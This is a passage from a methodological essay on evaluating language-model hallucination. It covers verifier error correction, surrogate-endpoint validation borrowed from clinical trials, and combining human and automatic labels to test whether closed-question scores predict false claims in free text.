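true = (observed − 0.158) ÷ (0.806 − 0.158)

An observed rate of 22.3% gives an estimated true rate of 10%, but this estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the real false-alarm rate were 12%, the true rate would be 15%, and if it were 20%, the true rate would be about 4%. An observed rate below 15.8% gives a negative estimate, which would mean that the audit's figures don't fit the new data or that the sample is too small.

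The false-alarm rate could easily differ between sets of texts. Obeso and colleagues warn that passages from Wikipedia are probably easier to check than a model's own hallucinations. They also count a detail as hallucinated if the labeler can't find enough information about it. A model that writes about obscure people would therefore get more false alarms than one that writes about celebrities. Using the same correction for both would make the first model look less accurate than it is.

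The two audit figures also have different denominators. The 80.6% is a share of all planted errors, while the 15.8% is a share of only the unchanged details that the labeler marked. The labeler gave the right label whenever it marked a phrase containing a planted error, and the 175 errors it missed were all in phrases it never marked. The correction assumes that a missed error is counted as a correct detail, but it is actually left out of the total.

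We can correct for this. Among marked details, every error gets a flag, so an observed rate of 22.3% means that about 7.7% of the marked details are wrong. If the labeler misses the same share of correct details as of false ones, the true rate for the whole text is also 7.7%. If it marks every correct detail, the true rate is 9.4%. Obeso and colleagues don't report how many correct details the labeler missed, so we can't tell from the audit where the true rate lies in this range.

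An audit is most useful when the planted errors resemble the ones the model makes. *DeepFact* (2026) hides altered sentences among those that human experts check in research reports. The alterations include reversed causes, missing qualifications and citations to the wrong source. Unlike a test based on changed dates and numbers, this kind of test can measure how often a verifier catches false relations. Even a good audit corrects only the overall rate, because it doesn't show which flags are wrong.

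### Back to classification

Once a program has split a biography into claims, checking them is a classification task in which each claim gets one of two or three labels. Research on classification error applies directly to this step, because the verifier can favor one label or mislabel claims where the reference has gaps, just as a model that extracts relations can.

The earlier steps have no counterpart in relation extraction, and they can introduce their own errors. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested how splitting affects the checking of short claims that came with evidence. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, checking each claim directly gave an F1 of 86.2%, while three methods that split it first gave 81.1% to 85.9%. With a smaller model, direct checking scored 87.6% and the splitting methods 81.5% to 83.5%. Splitting may still help with long texts, where a verifier has to search for evidence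 on many separate facts.

*EAVer* separates the two sources of error by comparing the extracted claims with a reference list before scoring the labels. The extraction score falls if the splitter misses claims or adds extra ones. But *EAVer* matches claims by similarity of wording, so if the splitter changed "opened in 1958" to "opened in 1956", the altered claim would probably still count as a match.

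A hallucination rate for free text is therefore a classification error rate for the claims that the splitter extracted and the filter kept. If the rate falls, the model may have made fewer false claims, or the splitter or filter may have left more of them out.

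## What study would show that a closed test predicts hallucination in free text?

Measuring false claims in free text takes much more work than grading a closed test. Medicine has a similar problem. A cancer trial may have to run for years to show whether a drug prolongs survival, so researchers often measure something sooner, such as a blood marker or the size of a tumor. They call this measure a surrogate endpoint, and the outcome it stands in for is the true endpoint. We can treat a closed test as a surrogate endpoint and the rate of false claims in free text as the true endpoint.

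A plausible surrogate can be badly wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration approved two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, but the drugs turned out to be harmful (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000, *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*).

### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate only if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid way to test whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true endpoint, the main requirement is

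f(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = f(*T* | *S*)

Once we know the surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve our prediction of the true outcome. The surrogate result must also help predict that outcome.

For hallucination, *Z* is whether a model has had a remedy, *S* is whether it answers a closed question about a fact correctly, and *T* is whether it states the same fact correctly in a biography. Suppose that in biographies a model misstates 20% of the facts it got right in the closed test and 80% of those it got wrong. Under Prentice's criterion, a remedy can move facts from one group to the other, but it must not change those two error rates. If the remedy raises closed accuracy from 50% to 70%, the overall error rate in biographies must therefore fall from 50% to 38%. A remedy that also makes the model recheck its drafts would violate the criterion, because rechecking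 improves biographies without changing any closed answers.

Whether a measure is a valid surrogate depends on the treatment. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, a closed test could predict how teaching a model more facts affects hallucination in free text, but not how teaching it to abstain does.

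The criterion is hard to confirm because researchers have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect once they account for the surrogate, and failing to detect such an effect doesn't prove there is none.

### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse and colleagues proposed using many randomized trials instead. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, *a*, and its effect on the true endpoint, *b*. In the simplest version, the surrogate's quality is the squared correlation between the two:

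R² = cov(*a*, *b*)² ÷ (var(*a*) × var(*b*))

In trials of ovarian cancer treatments, R² was about 0.94 when the time until the disease progressed was the surrogate for survival. For an eye disease, with vision at six months as the surrogate for vision at one year, R² was 0.69, which was considered too low.

A surrogate measure can predict which patients do well without predicting which treatments work. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. Patients who had no detectable tumor left after initial treatment had less than half the risk of a later relapse or similar event (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Across the trials, however, a treatment's effect on tumor clearance barely predicted its effect on later outcomes (R² = 0.03). One possible reason is that low-risk patients tend to do well on both measures,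 whatever the treatment. Easy facts could have the same effect in tests of language models, because a model is likely to get a famous person's birthplace right in any format.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) applies the trial-level approach to language-model tests, treating each change to a system as a trial. Schultzberg distinguishes four kinds of evidence, which the table adapts to hallucination.

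| What we compare | Question |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the automatic grader agree with people? |
| Models | Do models with better closed scores make fewer false claims? |
| Facts | Are facts that a model gets right in the closed test more likely to be right in its free text? |
| Remedies | Do remedies that help more on the closed test also help more in free text? |

Only the comparison of remedies shows whether we can choose a remedy by its score on the closed test. Schultzberg proves that results for individual units, such as facts, can disagree completely with results for remedies, in either direction.

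### Ten models and ten remedies

The following numbers are invented. Ten models take a closed test and write biographies.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-test errors (%) | 50 | 46 | 42 | 38 | 34 | 30 | 26 | 22 | 18 | 14 |
| False claims (%) | 36 | 38 | 30 | 31 | 24 | 26 | 19 | 20 | 13 | 13 |

The correlation is 0.97, because the stronger models do better on both tests. Researchers then try ten remedies on model 5, one at a time, and record the changes in percentage points.

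| Remedy | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-test errors | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −10 | −12 | −14 | −16 | −18 | −20 |
| False claims | −2 | −8 | +1 | −1 | −5 | −6 | +2 | −3 | −7 | −1 |

The correlation here is −0.02. Someone choosing a remedy by the closed test would pick J. From the trend across models, we would expect J to cut false claims by about 14 points, but it cuts them by only 1. Remedy B, which looks nearly useless on the closed test, works best in free text.

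A strong correlation across models is easy to get because most tests partly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), base models' general capability scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their scores on medical exam questions and 0.90 with their scores on everyday physical reasoning. Both tests were components of the general score, which raises the correlations somewhat. The correlation of 0.98 between short and long answers in UNCLE is also across models, so it doesn't show whether a remedy that improves short answers will improve long ones.

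The table of Jana and colleagues' image-description results compares real remedies across eight combinations of model and method. Across these combinations, the correlation between improvement in POPE F1 and improvement in CHAIRs is about −0.4. The eight results come from only two models, so the true correlation could easily be zero or moderately positive. Small samples can also mislead in comparisons between models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks with 7 models, but +0.02 with 18.

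### One fact in five forms

A better study would test the same facts in five forms. SLAQ already tests each fact both in a short question and as a requested part of a long answer, and *Investigating Symbolic Triggers of Hallucination in Gemma Models Across HaluEval and TruthfulQA* (2025) converts the same questions into open, multiple-choice and odd-one-out formats. The five forms, listed in the table, also include relation labels and unprompted mentions.

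| Form | Example | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Relation label | Choose the relation between Kirkaldy and Baltimore | A wrong label |
| Yes/no question | Was Kirkaldy born in Gloucester, Virginia? | "Yes" |
| Short answer | In which city was Kirkaldy born? | Another city |
| Requested part of a long answer | Write about Kirkaldy's life, including her birthplace | Another city |
| Unprompted mention | Write about Kirkaldy's life | Another city, if the text gives one |

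Every form should let the model decline to answer, and the researchers should count correct, false and missing answers separately. The list of relation labels needs a "don't know" option as well as the no-relation label, because the no-relation label is a claim that can be false.

The study needs two runs, one for faithfulness and one for factuality. In the faithfulness run, every prompt includes the same short document, and only that document determines what is correct. Some documents should contain altered facts, such as a birthplace changed to Boston, so that a model can't answer correctly from memory. In the factuality run, the model gets no document, and the researchers check its answers against a fixed set of records. They should compare the five forms only within a run.

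Some items should be unanswerable. In the document run, this means removing the birthplace from some documents. In the memory run, the researchers can ask about invented people and companies. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, with 3,000 questions covering 15 relations. They counted any specific answer as a hallucination. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible clashes with real names in only five questions.

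The models invented answers more often for relations where a linear formula could approximately turn the model's internal representation of the subject into that of the answer. Across relations, this property's correlation with the hallucination rate was 0.58 to 0.84 for the four main models. Each of the five forms should therefore use the same mix of relations. Otherwise, a difference between questions about countries and questions about chief executives could look like a difference between forms.

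The study should also control for length, because a remedy can reduce false claims just by making texts shorter. The researchers could request texts of 100 and 300 words and report the numbers of correct and false claims.

### Choosing and testing the remedies

The study should include dozens of remedies of a few types, such as cautious prompts, training to abstain and rewards for accurate long text. Each remedy's effect is the error rate with the remedy minus the error rate without it, measured on the same facts.

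Researchers should analyze each type of intervention separately, because pooling them can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one type. Suppose training methods greatly improve scores on both the closed and free-text tests, while prompts hardly improve either. The pooled results form two clusters that look like a trend, even if closed scores can't predict which prompt or training method works best in free text. Schultzberg constructs a case in which R² is 0 within each of two groups but 0.81 when they are pooled.

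Kim and colleagues found that existing methods often correct wrong answers that depend on how a question is worded, but are much less effective on those that persist across rewordings. If the closed test contains more of the easily corrected errors than free text does, a remedy will look better on the test. The study should therefore report the remedy's effect on each kind of error separately.

People also need to check samples of text from before and after each remedy, because the remedy may change the verifier's accuracy. In an example from Schultzberg, an automatic judge recognizes 90% of good outputs from the original system but only 87% from the changed one. A real improvement of 2 points then looks like a decline of 0.25 points, and adding more automatic labels would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

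Agreement with another quick automatic measure isn't enough to replace these checks. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, tested a score calculated from the first 50 characters of each answer. The score weakly predicted whether the expected words would appear later in the text (AUC 0.63), but it ranked answers by correctness no better than chance.

### Combining human and automatic labels

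Having people check every claim for dozens of remedies would be very expensive. Prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of automatic ones. The basic estimate is

automatic rate on the large set − (automatic rate − human rate) on the checked set

Suppose a model's biographies contain 10,400 claims, and people check a random 400. They judge 60 of these false, or 15%. The verifier flags 92 of the same 400, or 23%, including 50 of the 60 false ones. It therefore overestimates the error rate by 8 points. It flags 22% of the other 10,000 claims, and subtracting 8 points gives a corrected estimate of 14%.

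The 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(variance of (automatic − human) ÷ *n* + variance of automatic ÷ *N*)

where *n* is the number of claims that people checked and *N* is the number that only the verifier checked.

| Method | Estimated share of false claims | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 22% | ±0.8 points, ignoring its bias |
| People alone | 15% | ±3.5 points |
| Basic correction | 14% | ±3.5 points |
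| Weighted correction | 14.5% | ±2.8 points |

The basic correction is no more precise than the human labels alone because this verifier makes so many mistakes. The weighted version multiplies the automatic labels in the estimate by a number λ. With λ = 0 it uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the basic correction. At the best value here, about 0.49, having people check 400 claims gives the same precision as having them check about 614 without the verifier. According to *PPI++* (2023), choosing λ from the data is essentially never worse than using human labels alone.

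The method assumes that the checked claims are a random sample of the same kind of text and that nobody used their labels to train the verifier. These margins also assume that claims are independent, but errors can cluster within a biography, so it would be safer to sample whole biographies and calculate the margin from the differences between them. People should read those biographies in full, because labels on extracted claims can't correct for false claims that the splitter did not extract.

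A remedy should be judged by the change in the error rate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts the method to compare two systems on the same inputs and tests it on machine translation. When automatic labels far outnumber human ones, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.6 would save about 36% of the labels, but one of 0.3 would save only 9%. The researchers should therefore choose a verifier whose score differences correlate well with the human ones, even if another verifier is more accurate on a single model's output.

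### What would count as transfer

The researchers should set the pass and fail conditions before they see the results. They could model these conditions on a rule from IQWiG, Germany's health technology institute. As *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis* describes it, a surrogate passes if the trials are reliable and the whole 95% confidence interval for the correlation between treatment effects is above 0.85. If the whole interval is below 0.7, the institute doesn't accept the surrogate.

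In this study, a pass would count as transfer for that type of remedy, and a fail would refute transfer for that type. The table shows roughly how many remedies the study would need, assuming the remedies are independent and their effects are measured precisely.

| Observed correlation | Remedies needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 15 | Transfer |
| 0.90 | 86 | Transfer |
| 0.50 | 41 | No transfer |
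| 0 | 9 | No transfer |

The ten invented remedies would be enough to reject the closed test. Real effects are harder to measure, and noise makes the correlation look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's main example, noise in both measurements reduces a true R² of 0.6 to an observed 0.24. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the known sampling noise from the variances before calculating R². Without that correction, the study could reject a good closed test.

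A strong correlation alone would not be enough. *Using Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Methods to Incorporate Real-World Evidence* describes an older standard from Daniels and Hughes: if a treatment has no effect on a perfect surrogate, it has no effect on the true outcome. If remedies that leave closed scores unchanged still reduce false claims in free text by 5 points on average, the closed test misses part of what they do. The researchers should also use the fitted relationship to predict the effects of new remedies of the same type, then check those predictions.

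One apparent failure wouldn't refute transfer. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer-screening trials with a valid surrogate. On average, the effect on the surrogate was statistically significant in 76% of the trials, but the effect on deaths was significant in only 37%. Similarly, a remedy could produce a clear improvement on the closed test and an uncertain one in free text only because false claims are harder to measure there.

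If the result falls between pass and fail, perhaps only large improvements on the closed test are informative. In Schultzberg's example, where the true R² is 0.6, a change must improve the test score by at least 2.94 points for the risk of no real benefit to be 10% or less. Only 14% of changes improve the score that much.

A closed test that passes this study may stop predicting hallucination in free text as models and remedies change. In cancer research, for comparison, Buyse, Saad and colleagues report that progression-free survival, the time until the disease progresses or the patient dies, was a reasonable surrogate for overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer when patients had few further treatments available, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis, after more treatments had become available for patients whose disease had progressed, the R² was 0.46. Developers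 who rely on a closed test should therefore keep measuring false claims in free text for a random sample of the remedies they adopt or reject.
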